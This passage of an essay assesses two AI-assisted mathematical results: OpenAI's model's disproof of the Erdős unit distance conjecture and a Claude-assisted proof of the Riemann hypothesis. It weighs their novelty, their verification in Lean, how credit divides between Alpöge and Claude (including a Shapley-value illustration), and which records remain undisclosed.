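They differ over how original it is. Shankar believes it shows that models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas". Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, more modestly told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Bloom was a little less surprised when he learned that the result was a counterexample and a natural extension of Erdős's grid. A proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed new geometric tools. Gowers first misheard the news as a proof, spent an evening wondering whether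 mathematicians were finished, and was relieved the next morning.

Wood, who dissents most strongly, believes that the same experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as long looking for one as they spent studying the model's. This may be true, but Wood adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group. Her experts would also have known from the start that the search was worthwhile, and that knowledge was a large part of what the model supplied. Tsimerman, who had tried the problem, warns that it is always tempting to call a finished proof obvious.

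Daniel Litt, also of the University of Toronto, finds the result exciting in itself but guesses that the model "got lucky" with a problem where experts had missed something. About half of the long runs succeeded, so any luck was in the choice of problem rather than in the run. Litt also suspected that such problems would not be rare, and OpenAI's October release, with full solutions to more than 200 open problems, suggests he was right.

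The disproof has also been useful. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom and three other mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another long-standing Erdős conjecture, about sums and products of numbers. This influence is some evidence of novelty, though not proof, because experts would have gained little from an argument they already had.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, all have real part 1/2. It limits how irregularly the prime numbers occur, since it implies that a standard estimate of how many primes there are below *x* is never wrong by much more than the square root of *x*.

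The proof is correct, and computers have checked every step. The original version was about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all the files compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second, independently written checker found no errors. He also explains why the formal statements match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, which a proof checker cannot establish. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed Rubinstein's checks.

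The theorem is new to the world, and an overlooked earlier proof is hardly conceivable.

The method's novelty is much harder to judge. Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one that Sergei Stepanov devised for an analogous problem about functions instead of whole numbers. The new proof combines it with Fourier analysis and with theta lifts, tools from the theory of automorphic forms. That description suggests a recombination with substantial new ideas, but specialists need a readable proof before they can judge. Rubinstein's draft guide is already 265 pages long, and it still reduces the main inequality to 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Experts are certain that the theorem is true but only partly understand why, whereas with the unit distance conjecture they could understand the whole argument quickly and spend their time on its originality.

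### Dividing the credit between Alpöge and Claude

By Alpöge's account, he chose the problem, having prepared for it since his student days. He was working on combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and then guided Claude towards the corresponding situation for the real problem. After that, Claude increasingly led. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One of Claude's suggestions, about how long a chain of theta lifts the proof should use, amazed him. He admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics.

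This is valuable evidence, but it comes from one participant, Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Giving Claude a lot of credit benefits Anthropic, though it also reduces Alpöge's own credit for a famous theorem. He released the proof without the conversations that led to it, so outsiders cannot check who suggested what.

Even a complete record wouldn't by itself show how to divide the credit. Suppose Claude proposed 20 approaches and Alpöge recognised the seventeenth as promising. Counting ideas would give Claude all the credit, although choosing well among them may have been the hardest part. Author lists are no better. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the unit distance paper names only OpenAI as its author, although OpenAI's Lijie Chen used the model and two colleagues, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, verified the proof.

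A better approach is to ask how well each partner would have done without the other. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, gives each partner the average of what they add alone and what they add by joining the other. Suppose that Claude alone would have succeeded 20% of the time, Alpöge alone never, and the two together always. Claude adds 20 percentage points alone and 100 by joining Alpöge, which averages to 60. Alpöge adds 0 alone and 80 by joining Claude, which averages to 40. If neither could have succeeded alone, each would get 50, regardless of who had more of the ideas. The formula measures how much the result depended on each partner, which is only one meaning of credit.

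In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had produced another new result as a by-product. Scientific American reported that people did little more than encourage it, with messages such as "keep going". Claude's failure with so little help suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered in November. But the model, the computing budget and the time available may also have changed, and one failure doesn't show that Claude would always fail.

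Anthropic could run the missing experiment by taking the version of Claude that Alpöge used, cutting off its web access, and giving fresh copies all, some or none of his guidance. The shortest set of hints that still leads to a proof would be a good measure of what he contributed.

### The completed scoring sheet

| Question | Unit distance conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | Yes | Yes |
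| New to whom? | The world | The world |
| Earlier publication of the result? | None found | None found |
| Closest relatives | Erdős's grid; number fields used for codes and sphere packing | Stepanov's argument |
| Recombination or further invention? | Mainly recombination, with one step that was hard to find | Unknown until specialists can read a full proof |
| Does the model find it again? | Yes, in almost half of runs with the most thinking time | Unknown |
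| Attempts before the first success | Unknown | Unknown, but an attempt reported in August failed |
| Computing cost | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who chose the problem? | OpenAI's researchers | Alpöge |
| Who chose the approach? | The model, unless the prompt hinted at it | Alpöge at first, then increasingly Claude |
| Human guidance during the work | None reported | Substantial, but the amount is unknown |
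| Results on other problems tried | Unknown | Unknown |

For the unit distance conjecture, the most useful undisclosed information is which other problems OpenAI tried and how each attempt turned out. It would not change the assessment of the disproof, but it could greatly change the assessment of the model. For the Riemann hypothesis, the most useful undisclosed information is the full record of Alpöge's conversations with Claude. That record could change an assessment more than any other disclosure, because the public evidence is consistent both with Claude carrying out Alpöge's plan and with Claude finding most of the approach itself.
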